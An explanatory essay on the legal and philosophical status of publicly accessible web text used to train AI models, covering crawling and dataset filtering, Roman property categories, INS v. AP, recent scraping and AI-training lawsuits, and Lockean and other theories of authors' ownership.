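# Is public web text unowned, private property or shared heritage? Theories of appropriation and AI training

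## What is copied from the web, and who can own it

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need enormous amounts of text for training. Developers get most of it by scraping the web, which means copying pages in bulk with automated tools. During training, they adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the text. Developers pay some large publishers for material, but they rarely ask permission from people who write ordinary web pages.

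Whether AI developers may copy publicly accessible text, and what they owe if they do, depends partly on what kind of thing that text is. Publicly accessible text here means text that anyone can open online without payment or login. Some people treat it as open to all, so that a developer wrongs nobody by copying it. Others treat it as the property of its authors, who may refuse or charge for its use. Still others treat it as a heritage held for everyone, and think that whoever profits from it should share the gains. The terms used in these arguments come from much older disputes over wild animals, the sea, colonised land and minerals, and they carry legal consequences that people who use them loosely do not always intend.

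### From a web page to a model's weights

When a newspaper puts an article online outside its paywall, a reader's browser fetches it from the publisher's server. A crawler, a program that requests page after page and saves what comes back, fetches it the same way. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, an American non-profit, founded in 2007, that lets anyone download its archive of over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that two weeks of crawling collected 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts (roughly, separate sites), including 830 million at addresses the crawler had never visited before. The archive holds the raw page and, in separate files, the plain text extracted from it, so an archived article exists in two copies outside the newspaper's control.

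Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list nine open training corpora that draw on Common Crawl and note that later filtering cannot recover a page the crawler never fetched. Some developers therefore run their own crawlers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used its crawler, AI2Bot, to gather 238 million PDF documents, mostly from academic sites. According to its report *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2Bot identified itself, avoided paywalled material and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers it wants to keep away.

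Other crawlers do not always follow robots.txt. Butterick, in *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*, describes the file as a statement of preference, since nothing in it stops a program that ignores it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite a finding by TollBit, a company that sells publishers ways to charge bots, that 30 percent of scrapes go against explicit robots.txt instructions. Adding an entry to the file also does not remove pages that a crawler has already saved, so Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl both stop scraping and remove protected material from its datasets, as Southern (2026) reported in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

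The developer first downloads the archive, which makes another copy, and then filters it. *Olmo 3* documents this filtering in detail. The laboratory began with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language (only English stayed) cut these to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of the remainder were exact duplicates, largely because crawlers revisit the same pages. Removing these, then near-duplicates and repeated passages, left 9.7 billion documents. Software sorted them by topic and quality, and the final mix drew on 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty of the original documents.

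Where several sites carried nearly the same text, the laboratory kept the version the crawler had fetched most recently. If an aggregator reposts the newspaper's article and the crawler reaches the aggregator after the newspaper, the corpus keeps the aggregator's page and drops the newspaper's. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* notes that cleaning can also delete the name of the author or copyright owner along with buttons and advertisements. The file used to train the model may therefore not show whose article it was.

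A program called a tokeniser then turns the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anyone with the same tokeniser can turn the numbers back into the article, so the tokenised file is another copy in a different format. The Olmo 3 mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl pages supplied 76 percent of them, academic documents 14 percent, computer code 7 percent, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04 percent. A 1,000-token article makes up about one part in six billion of the mix. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a larger corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, which includes Common Crawl pages up to October 2025 and machine-made text.

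Training involves further copying. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) explains that the developer moves the dataset to fast storage and loads works in batches, which creates temporary copies. For every token in a batch, the model predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. In the Copyright Office's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment makes "people" a little more likely after "there are few". Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens.

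The Copyright Office concluded that building a dataset from protected works "clearly" involves the right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not contest the point. It is less clear whether the weights contain a copy. Google told the Office that no copy of the training data exists in the model, while music and news publishers gave examples of models that reproduced lyrics and articles almost word for word. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, reconcile the two positions. They explain that the patterns stored in training range from very general to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the text itself.

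The answer therefore depends on the work. Researchers found that the model GPT-J 6B had memorised at least 1 percent of its training corpus of over 200 million documents, and duplication in the corpus is one of the factors that raise the rate. An article that appears once probably leaves only a faint statistical effect, while a passage repeated on hundreds of sites may survive nearly intact. The U.S. Copyright Office's legal test also depends on whether the model has retained "substantial protectable expression" from the work, as quoted in Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

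### Three meanings of "publicly available"

Developers usually say they train on "publicly available" data. Butterick, a lawyer who publishes his own writing online, objects that the phrase suggests text its author chose to post, when in practice it covers every byte a crawler can reach. The phrase conflates three things that can each be true of a text without the others: anyone can read it, it is free of copyright, and the rights holder posted it.

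The Pile, an open corpus that several developers have used, contained both Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote and released for reuse, and Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Butterick found several copies of his own book through Anna's Archive, a site that links to pirated works. He can block crawlers from his own website, but they can still copy his book from pirate sites, which seldom block them.

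Copyright gives the author of an original text exclusive rights over it, above all the right to copy it, even if the text carries no copyright notice. A licence is the rights holder's permission, often with conditions, to do something copyright would otherwise forbid. Fair use is an American defence that allows some copying without permission, and courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors. A text-and-data-mining exception is a statutory rule that allows people to copy works for automated analysis. The European Union's general exception covers anyone with lawful access to a work, unless the rights holder opts out.

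Because copyright needs no notice, a page that says nothing about its terms is normally a protected page whose owner has granted no explicit licence. Much of the web is like this, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes an automated search for the minority of pages that do declare a licence. Even a declared licence proves only what the person who posted the page was willing to declare. Five texts, all of them within a crawler's reach, show the range:

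| Text | Can anyone read it? | Is it free of copyright? | Did the rights holder post it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article outside the paywall | Yes | No | Yes |
| Volunteer's answer on a forum | Yes | No; the writer usually keeps the copyright and licenses the site | Yes |
| Wikipedia entry | Yes | No; a licence allows copying on conditions | Yes, through many contributors |
| Novel on a pirate site | Yes | No | No |
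| Community's traditional story, posted by an outsider | Yes | Often, though the outsider's own wording may have copyright | The law may recognise no rights holder; the community did not post it |

The company that runs the forum also lays claim to the volunteer's answer. Botero Arcila's early 2024 essay *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* describes how Reddit changed its terms to require commercial users of its data interface to make a separate agreement with the company, probably for a fee. The volunteer who wrote the answer is not a party to that agreement.

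Copyright does not easily settle who can own a traditional story. It generally requires an identifiable author and expires after a fixed term, so an old oral story may be in the public domain, meaning that no copyright covers it. Yet its community may have firm rules about who tells it and when. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points to the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which assert a community's collective control over such material in addition to the rights of individuals.

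### Unowned, open to all, private or shared

Roman lawyers had several terms for things outside private ownership, and Rose (2003), in *Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators*, applies them to ideas and texts. A res nullius is a thing that nobody owns yet, such as a wild animal or a fish, and the first person to take it may own it. A res communis, such as the air or the oceans, is open to everyone's use, and nobody may take the whole of it. Twentieth-century international law added common heritage, a category for resources that no one may appropriate and that are managed for the benefit of all. The leading example is the minerals of the deep seabed.

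| Category | Who may use it | Who may own it | Whom the user owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res nullius | Anyone, until someone takes it | The first taker | Nobody |
| Res communis | Everyone | Nobody, as a whole | Nobody, so long as others can still use it |
| Private property | The owner, and those whom the owner or the law permits | The owner | The owner, on the owner's terms |
| Common heritage | Those whom the managing body admits | Nobody | Everyone, through a share of the benefits |

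People who call the web an "unowned commons" confuse res nullius, a thing nobody owns, with res communis, a thing open to everyone's use. Both let a developer copy a page without asking, but the taker of a res nullius may then exclude everyone else from it, whereas a company that draws on a res communis cannot object when another company does the same. A developer that appeals to openness when it collects text, and to ownership when others want what it has collected, needs to justify the switch.

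Res nullius and res communes are easy to confuse because one resource can fit both categories at different scales. The ocean is open to all, for example, but a fish belongs to whoever catches it. Scholars also use the terms inconsistently. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, call the open seas and the atmosphere res nullius, although these are Rose's standard examples of res communes.

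Rose adds that published writing is by nature as ownerless as the air, because nobody can capture a sentence as a hunter captures a deer. In her account, intellectual property law lets someone appropriate things that otherwise could not be owned. If that is right, the author appropriates a new text by writing it, before any crawler can copy it. Works whose copyright has expired become open to all again.

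"Commons" can mean an open-access resource, from which nobody has the right to exclude anyone, or a governed one, which a community shares under rules about who may use it and how. Hess and Ostrom blame much muddled thinking on the biologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons" imagined a pasture "open to all" and treated all shared pastures as open. Field studies found many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that were regulated by their own users, who often kept outsiders out.

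Online commons tend to have different kinds of rules. Wikipedia is open to everyone, but whoever republishes its text must credit it and release adaptations under the same terms. Botero Arcila distinguishes this kind of open commons, where everybody has the same privileges, from the closed groups that Ostrom studied. Macpherson and Tumadóttir use the word more broadly. Their "knowledge commons" includes Wikipedia and library collections, but also much online journalism, even though most of that journalism is legally private property that is free to read.

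Hess and Ostrom also break ownership into separate rights, including access, the right to enter and enjoy a resource without using any of it up, and extraction, the right to take units away. For example, a hiker may have access to a forest where only a logger has the right of extraction. A newspaper that puts an article on an open page clearly grants readers access. Publishers and developers disagree about whether bulk copying counts as access or extraction. The comparison with a forest doesn't settle the question, because logging removes trees and copying removes nothing.

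### Why text differs from land or ore

Economists describe that difference with two terms. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it at reasonable cost. A doughnut is both, and a sunset is neither. A fishery is rival but hard to keep people out of, so fishers can ruin it. Ore is rival because once one company mines a tonne, no other company can have it. Land is rival too, because two farmers cannot plant different crops in the same soil in the same season.

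Text is non-rival, so a thousand developers can copy the newspaper article and leave the original unchanged. The usual case for owning land rests on two practical arguments, that owners prevent overuse and that they invest because they will reap the returns. Rose points out that the overuse argument does not apply to text, which leaves only the argument from investment (along with claims from labour or personality, which also apply to land). The case for private ownership is therefore weaker for text than for a field, though the investment argument can still be strong.

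Web text is only partly excludable. A publisher can put an article behind a login, but a writer who wants readers cannot keep the text secret, so an open page has little protection besides the law and the site's own tools for blocking bots.

The text is not rival, but the resources that maintain it and the readers it attracts are. Garrido-Merchán notes that hosting, checking and documenting a collection take continuing labour and money. Butterick worries about a chatbot that answers the questions that used to bring people to his site, without ever copying a sentence of his. In the case of the traditional story, copying may not even leave the original intact. Rose remarks that some religious ceremonies stay secret because publicity can undermine them. If the story is of that kind, each further copy adds to the harm that the outsider began by posting it.

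## The case that public text is open to all

People who think developers may copy publicly accessible text without asking usually argue that the things a model learns from a page never belonged to its author. Few claim that nobody owns the text itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made a broader claim in June 2024, when he told an interviewer that people had long understood material on the open web to be "freeware", though he called sites that had forbidden scraping a grey area. Freeware is software that its owner gives away, usually while keeping the copyright, and no law puts web pages in that class. Developers have since relied more on fair use. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the government to preserve models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, thereby accepting that the material was under copyright. In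 May 2026 the American law firm Ropes & Gray summarized the developers' argument that training is "transformative" because a model learns patterns and does not copy expression, and that a chatbot serves a different purpose from the works it was trained on.

### What copyright leaves free

Copyright covers the wording of a newspaper article but not its facts or ideas, which anyone may use. A reporter who reads that a bridge has closed may write her own story about the closure. Defenders of open use apply the same rule to patterns in text. It is a fact about English that "people" often follows "there are few", and Jane Austen does not own that fact because she wrote a sentence that fits it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to the UK Intellectual Property Office Copyright and AI Consultation*, a response to a British consultation that opened in December 2024, applies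 this point to AI. It argues that because a model's weights hold patterns, a right to refuse training might give authors more than copyright traditionally has.

Reading has never needed a licence. The American Copyright Act lets an owner control acts such as reproducing, adapting, distributing and publicly displaying a work, but not reading it. Someone who reads ten thousand articles and becomes a better writer owes the newspapers nothing beyond the cover price. Copying an article also does not take it from anyone, although the newspaper may lose readers later. Locke's condition that a taker leave "enough, and as good" for others is relevant to that loss.

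The difficulty is that a developer cannot collect the unprotected ideas and patterns in a text without also copying its protected expression. Defenders of this view reply that readers do the same, since a browser must copy a page before anyone can learn from it. They add that authors should not gain control of ideas by controlling the only text that contains them.

This reply works well if developers copy text only to reach the facts and ideas in it, which are free to use, but less well if the model retains whole passages or the developers want the wording itself. Developers do want the wording to some extent, because a model learns to write well from good prose, and a bare list of an article's facts would make a much poorer training text. The distinction between ideas and expression therefore does not settle the question, and American judges have treated it as one of fair use in cases such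 as Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta.

### The news agencies' quarrel

U.S. Supreme Court justices argued over a similar question in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). Both parties gathered news and telegraphed it to newspapers. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of about 950 dailies, which shared annual costs of some $3.5 million. International News Service (INS) was a company that served about 400 papers and spent more than $2 million a year. During the First World War, foreign governments restricted INS's access to news from Europe.

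INS bought early editions of AP papers in the eastern cities, read the bulletins those papers posted in public, and wired the news west. Because western cities are hours behind eastern ones, a western paper that subscribed to INS could print AP's news as early as its local AP rival, and occasionally earlier. AP also accused INS of bribing newspaper employees and of persuading AP members to break its rules, but only the copying of published news was before the Supreme Court.

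AP had no copyright to rely on because, it said, it sent out too many dispatches to copyright them. Copyright would not have covered the news itself anyway, which Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the majority, called "the history of the day". Pitney accepted much of INS's argument. Once a paper had printed the news, AP had no property in it against the public, and anyone who bought a copy could pass on the contents for free. But he held that the news was "quasi property" between the two agencies, because they were competitors that both gathered it at great expense in order to sell it, and he wrote that INS was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown".

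INS had argued that AP gave up the news by publishing it. Pitney answered that AP's members published it for the limited purpose of benefiting their readers, not for rivals to resell. If rivals could resell it, he reasoned, the return would no longer cover the cost of gathering it. His rule was narrow: it restrained INS only while the news was fresh, and each agency could still treat the other's report as a tip, investigate it and sell what it found.

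Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by Justice Joseph McKenna, argued that value and hard work do not create property, and that INS did wrong only by presenting AP's work as its own. He thought INS could keep using the news if it gave credit.

Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent gave the open-use position its best-known phrase. He wrote that knowledge and ideas become "free as the air to common use" once someone has voluntarily communicated them. In his view, they don't become property just because they cost money to produce and others would pay for them. He argued that businesses regularly profit from each other's efforts, as when a firm follows a pioneer into a new market, and that the law encourages this. Brandeis and Holmes were also beginning to think seriously about free speech in these years, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and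 News During Antitrust’s Formative Era* links that thinking to their opinions in the case.

Brandeis called the injustice of INS's conduct "obvious", but he objected to judges curing it by creating a new property right. A legislature could consider the readers of the 400 papers that depended on INS, and it could choose remedies that a court could not design. It might allow damages but no injunction, or protect only agencies that agreed to supply every paper at reasonable rates. It might also do nothing. In 1884 a Senate committee had advised against a bill that would have given newspapers exclusive use of their contents for eight hours.

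Neither opinion fits AI training exactly. Pitney's rule applied to a competitor that sold the same fresh news at the same time. It fits a chatbot that repeats this morning's report to the newspaper's own readers far better than it fits the use of a five-year-old article to adjust a model's weights. Brandeis's phrase is narrower than it seems out of context. He was writing about uncopyrighted news, and he accepted that authors could own literary works. He said they owned the form or sequence of the words, not the knowledge in them.

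Brandeis also thought that an owner who published a text generally, without copyright, gave it to the public even if it carried a printed restriction. That rule would make robots.txt pointless, but it dates from a time when authors had to claim copyright, which they no longer have to do. His view of facts has lasted better. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court held that facts can't be copyrighted, however much work goes into collecting them.

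### Roads and cargo

The comparison with air suggests that knowledge is open because nobody can fence it in. Rose points out that this reason weakens as technology and law improve. Governments now sell tradeable rights to catch fish and to pollute the air, though fish and air once seemed impossible to own. She finds a stronger reason in another Roman category, res publicae, which covered roads, harbours, bridges and rivers. People can easily seize these, and a single landowner with a gate can block a whole road.

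Rose argues that two things together justify keeping a road public. Private owners could obstruct it, and each new user benefits the others, since more traders make a bigger market. New users of ideas also benefit others, because writers and scientists build on one another's work. For ideas, the obstruction comes mostly from intellectual property law itself.

On this account, openness is a policy whose justification has limits. Rose's closest parallel to a Roman road is the internet's channels of communication, and she is more hesitant about the material that travels through them. Goods carried on an open road can still be privately owned, and the road is useful to trade because traders own things to sell. She reads copyright as a compromise in which a work stays private for a while to reward investment and then becomes public for good. Where private rights block new work in the meantime,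 she suggests fair use or mandatory licences.

On Rose's account, a developer therefore has a strong claim to use ideas and works whose copyright has expired, but has a claim to use recent wording only if the need for permission really does obstruct that use. Rose concedes that her distinction is harder to draw online, where sending anything means copying it.

### The cost of asking

Defenders of open use say that requiring permission would prevent AI training on public text altogether. They point to transaction costs, which are the costs of making a deal apart from the price, such as the cost of finding the owner and agreeing on terms. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that developers could not identify many of the owners. The final Olmo 3 training mix drew on 3.15 billion documents, and getting permission for one every minute without a break would take almost 6,000 years.

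Each text also adds very little to the model, so even a cheap negotiation could cost more than the text is worth. The center's example is Roald Dahl, whose complete works are a tiny fraction of all English writing. It adds that there is no obvious way to price a text at the training stage, because the money arrives only when the finished model produces something. Google told the White House in March 2025 that exceptions for publicly available material spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations.

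Collective licensing would reduce the cost by letting one body grant permission on behalf of many owners, as music societies do. The center doubts that it would cover independent writers, who often belong to no such body, and warns that a compulsory pool could become a monopoly. It also expects that models trained only on what large publishers license would reflect those publishers' view of the world. *ARTificial* (2024), a *Yale Law Journal* essay, warns that the usual intermediaries may keep the licence money and that individual artists can rarely afford to sue. It argues that copyright may be a poor way to pay for creative work, not that the work should go unpaid.

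These arguments are persuasive for an abandoned blog or a volunteer's forum answer, but much less so for a newspaper. A developer can find a national newspaper in a minute, and the center itself notes that some media companies have already struck deals. The difficulty of asking everyone also doesn't excuse ignoring owners who have already refused, because a crawler can check a site's robots.txt with a single request. The tiny value of each text also adds up over billions of texts. If individual payments are impractical, that supports a common fund as much as it supports no payment.

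The center would rather leave training free and strengthen authors' claims against outputs that closely resemble their work. That would help a novelist whose scenes reappear in a chatbot's answers, but not the thousands of people whose forum posts helped the model learn to explain a tax form.

### Whether a website can close a public page

The argument for open use has done best in court against websites, which usually do not own what their users write. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, scraped names, job titles and work histories from public LinkedIn profiles. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, forbids access to a computer "without authorization". According to Ropes & Gray, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded in 2022 that hiQ had probably not broken this law, because pages open to the public require no authorisation.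 The court also warned that letting social media companies decide who may collect data the companies do not own could create "information monopolies".

hiQ lost in the end. LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted, banned automated scraping, and LinkedIn prevailed in the district court on its contract claim. hiQ could open the pages without committing computer misuse and still break a promise by copying them.

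A contract of this kind may conflict with copyright law. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). X's terms say that users own their posts and grant X a non-exclusive licence, which allows X to publish the posts but not to stop others from doing so. The terms also forbid scraping, while X sells access to the data.

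Alsup held that the federal Copyright Act overrode X's state-law claims over scraping and selling posts. Otherwise, he reasoned, X could overrule its users' choices about their own work, prevent fair uses and restrict access to facts that Congress had left free. He explained that X did not take ownership of the posts because it wanted to collect fees without jeopardising the legal immunity that platforms have for other people's content.

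Bright Data said its victory showed that public information on the web "belongs to all of us", according to Silicon UK's *Judge Dismisses X Lawsuit Against Data-Scraping Firm*. The ruling does not go that far. Alsup rejected X's attempt to stop the scraping, but he wrote that users keep the rights in their posts, and he added in a later order that they can bar Bright Data from copying them.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the ruling as one of very few to test website terms against the purposes of copyright law. It notes that many Ninth Circuit cases had rejected a related copyright defence to contract claims.

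Many companies now forbid scraping in their terms of use, according to Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use*, so the disagreement between these cases matters for AI training. In June 2025, Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic for breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment and interference with its computers. Reddit made no copyright claim because it does not own its users' posts. A judge who followed Alsup would probably reject the parts of the suit that concern copying alone, whereas the outcome in hiQ favours Reddit.

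X filed a revised complaint, and in November 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of it to proceed. Alsup still rejected the claims over copying. He imagined a historian whose manuscript combines his own words with other people's quotations and raw facts, and a second historian who extracts only the quotations and facts. The first may have a claim if the second gained unlawful access to the manuscript, but he has none over the quotations and facts themselves, however long he took to collect them.

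X's claims over access to its servers went ahead. X alleged that scrapers accounted for 3 to 5 percent of its traffic but 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site, and that it spent over $100 million a year on extra server capacity because of them. Alsup decided only that these allegations, if true, would support a claim. The argument that copying takes nothing from anyone leaves out such costs. The text stays where it was, but the scraper fetches it using machines that the website pays for.

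### Using what is open and keeping others out

Openness binds developers too, so a company that trains on public text cannot stop others from doing the same. It may still have a claim to its model, because it has paid for engineers and computers, just as a miller on a public river owns the flour but not the river. Ownership of the weights is a separate question, however, and the miller's argument does not entitle the company to stop others from learning from what its model writes. The company defended its own training by arguing that learning from published text takes nothing from the author, so it would need a further reason to object when the text is its own.

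A rule of openness can also be consistent and still favour some people over others. Chander and Sunder (2004), in *The Romance of the Public Domain*, return to Hardin's pasture and observe that some villagers are much more likely than others to own cattle. A right to graze benefits the man with the largest herd most and does nothing for a family without a cow. Chander and Sunder call it a "romance" to believe that people will exploit a resource equally because the law opens it to all.

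Their main example is the TRIPS agreement, the 1994 treaty on intellectual property, which protected the entertainment and technology of rich countries but left poorer countries' genetic resources and traditional knowledge open to all. A company cannot claim to have invented a shaman's remedy, but it can say that the remedy is in the public domain and build a product on it. Rose similarly objects that lawyers have treated folklore and local crop varieties as unowned because no single author created them. She says the products of Shakespeare's Globe Theatre would also be unowned by that standard.

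Web text fits this description closely. Anyone may download Common Crawl, but few can pay for the computers needed to train a model on trillions of tokens. A forum volunteer therefore has the same right to the archive as the largest laboratory but can make almost no use of it.

Defenders can fairly answer that a duty to buy licences would make the inequality worse, since the largest companies could afford them while a non-profit such as the Allen Institute would struggle to license billions of pages. That is a good reason not to require a paid licence for every use, but Chander and Sunder instead want rules about who benefits from an open resource, including forms of property that a group can hold in common. The arguments for open use concern permission and do not settle how the gains should be divided, so a developer could be free to copy without asking and still owe a share of what it earns.

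## The case that public text belongs to its authors

Defenders of authors argue that developers need permission because almost every text on the web already has an owner. Someone who answers a question on a forum owns the copyright in her answer as soon as she saves it. American law grants copyright in "original works of authorship" once the author has fixed them in a lasting form, which can be a file on a server. She doesn't have to register the answer or even know that copyright exists. Most countries have the same rule, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids its members to impose formalities such as registration on one another's authors. To count as original, the answer only has to be in her own words and show a little creativity.

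An author keeps the copyright when she publishes, and it lasts for her life plus seventy years. If she is thirty now and lives to eighty, it will last until 2146. Brandeis's rule in INS v. AP, that publication gives an uncopyrighted text to the public, now covers hardly any new writing. A developer that copies her page therefore needs her permission or an exception such as fair use, and must show that the exception applies.

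### What an author owns

Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, titles, slogans or style. A novelist known for short sentences and unhappy endings cannot use it to stop other people, or a chatbot, from writing them too.

Even short posts can qualify for copyright. In a 2026 case about snippets of Reddit posts in Google's search results, the defendants argued that the snippets were too short to be protected. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge replied that the rule against copyrighting short phrases covers expressions of one to four words, such as names, and does not cover excerpts of several sentences.

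The same limits apply to AI training. The volunteer can object to the copies a developer makes while collecting and processing her text. Her copyright doesn't let her object that the finished model can give the same information she did or explain things in a slightly similar way.

### Labour and ownership

The law might be mistaken, so defenders of authors also make a moral argument, usually from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that people own the earth in common, but each person owns herself and therefore her labour. When she mixes her labour with something held in common, she makes it hers. Someone who gathers acorns in a wood owns them without needing anyone's consent, as long as she leaves "enough, and as good" for others.

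For a writer, the common stock is language, facts and ideas, and the labour is choosing and arranging words. The argument suits text better than land in one respect. A farmer who fences a field leaves less land for everyone else, but the volunteer leaves every word and every fact about plumbing for others to use. She claims only a sequence of sentences that nobody had before she wrote it. Locke himself suggested ending an author's property after a fixed period, perhaps fifty or seventy years, in a 1694 memorandum against the London printers' monopoly.

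Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights, found a gap in Locke's reasoning. When you mix something you own with something you don't, you sometimes just lose what you owned. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea, so that its molecules spread evenly through the water, and asked whether he would then own the sea or would have wasted his juice.

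An author can accept that pouring juice into the sea doesn't make the sea Nozick's, because copyright covers only her own sentences, not the language. His example is a bigger problem for an author who claims part of the finished model. Her article is a minute part of the training mix, and contributing it no more makes the model hers than the juice makes the sea his. The example is the same problem for a developer that claims a body of other people's writing because it worked hard on filtering it.

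The comparison fails in one way that favours developers, because the author still has her text after it is copied, whereas Nozick loses his juice. Edwin Hettinger built much of his essay *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) on that difference. He agreed that people have some right to the fruits of their labour, but thought it was at most a right to possess and use them. Copying a text leaves the author free to use it, so her labour alone doesn't explain why she may stop others from using it.

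Hettinger also argued that a text's value does not come only from its author. Writers inherit their language, their genres and most of their knowledge. Even if the volunteer deserves the value she added, she does not automatically deserve the text's full market value, and the two are very hard to separate. Deserving a reward also does not mean deserving property. A society could reward writers with fees, salaries, prizes or thanks. Property rewards them by market price, which often has little to do with effort. A joke that took a minute to write may earn more than a monograph that took ten years.

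Defenders of authors can answer the point about inheritance fairly easily. A carpenter also learned from others, and nobody concludes that her tables are free to take. Copyright also lets later writers use an author's ideas, just as she used her predecessors', and it eventually expires. The point about use is harder for them to answer. They can say that a writer's use of her text includes selling it, which she can't do if everyone may copy it. But this argument about income depends on whether copying reduces her sales, and Locke's argument was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

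Hettinger's objection doesn't justify developers taking text for free. If authors own less because they owe so much to other people, then a company whose model learned from billions of other people's pages owes at least as much. The labour argument gives authors a good claim to credit and to some return on their work, but a much weaker claim to forbid every use.

### The argument from consent

Some authors don't want money but object that they posted a text for one purpose and a company used it for another. Solove and Hartzog make a version of this argument about personal information in *The Great Scrape* (2025). They observe that most scrapers don't ask permission and continue until someone objects or blocks them. Website owners generally welcomed search engine crawlers because they brought readers, whereas scraping for other purposes benefits only the scraper.

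The argument that authors should control their text is strongest for texts that took little labour and would have no market price. Someone who describes his addiction on a forum may want other addicts to read the post, and may delete it a year later. Deleting it doesn't remove a copy from a training corpus. He has lost control over who knows something about him, and Locke's theory that labour creates property doesn't help to describe that loss.

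Developers can reply that people who post on the open web accept what normally happens there. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal judge in Nevada held that a writer had given Google an implied licence to keep copies of his pages, because he knew how to refuse and chose not to. This reasoning works poorly for older text, because a person who wrote a blog in 2012 could not have refused a use that nobody had told her about. OpenAI did not publish the name of its crawler, GPTBot, or instructions for blocking it until August 2023.

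A better reply is that consent matters only where someone has a right to refuse. A critic doesn't wrong a novelist by publishing a hostile review without her consent, and neither does a scholar who counts her adverbs. Lack of consent therefore can't establish ownership without some other right, such as copyright. Solove and Hartzog look to privacy law, which can protect personal facts that copyright doesn't cover but wouldn't protect an essay on steam engines.

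### Contracts, requests and locks

Website owners have tried to strengthen their position with other barriers, such as terms of service, which are a contract between the site and its visitors. Ropes & Gray explain that American courts generally enforce terms a visitor accepted by clicking a button, but are reluctant to enforce terms that are supposed to bind anyone who views the site, unless the visitor had notice of them. Crawlers don't click to accept terms, so much depends on whether their operators knew about them.

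A contract also binds fewer people than property does. *The Platform Property Paradox* (Guggenberger, 2026) quotes the philosopher Morris Cohen, who wrote in 1927 that "the essence of private property is always the right to exclude others". An owner can exclude everyone, but a website can enforce its terms only against those who agreed to them. A developer that downloaded the site's pages from Common Crawl and never visited the site itself would have a good argument that it had broken no promise.

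Reddit's suit against Anthropic is the main test of such terms in AI training. Anthropic moved the case from California state court to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back. She found that each claim involved something more than copying, such as breaking the rules on access or interfering with Reddit's privacy commitments to its users (Crowell & Moring client alert, 2026).

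Her order settled which court would hear the case, and Reddit has not yet proved its allegations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that federal judges must reject a case of this kind if there is any doubt about their jurisdiction, so the rule favoured Reddit. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The case still matters because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. If Reddit wins, a platform could forbid uses of its users' posts that copyright would allow, the result Alsup wanted to prevent in X's case against Bright Data.

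Robots.txt gives a site owner less legal protection than a contract does. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by ignoring its robots.txt files. The DMCA, a 1998 American law, forbids people to circumvent technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in New York in December 2025. He compared the file, which a crawler can ignore without having to get past any barrier, to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (quoted in Sookman 2025).

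Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and then reprogrammed its crawler to bypass them. Three days after his first ruling, Stein held that these allegations would make no difference, because robots.txt has an effect only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it. Breaking a promise to obey the file does not make it a technical barrier. Ziff Davis's claims over copying and over ChatGPT's outputs went ahead.

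A robots.txt file may have legal force in another way. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025), an article by Chien-Yi Chang and Xin He cited by Ropes & Gray, argues that under some conditions the file could create a contract or serve as notice that makes a scraper liable in tort. The file can't block a scraper, but an operator who has read it can no longer plead ignorance of the site owner's wishes.

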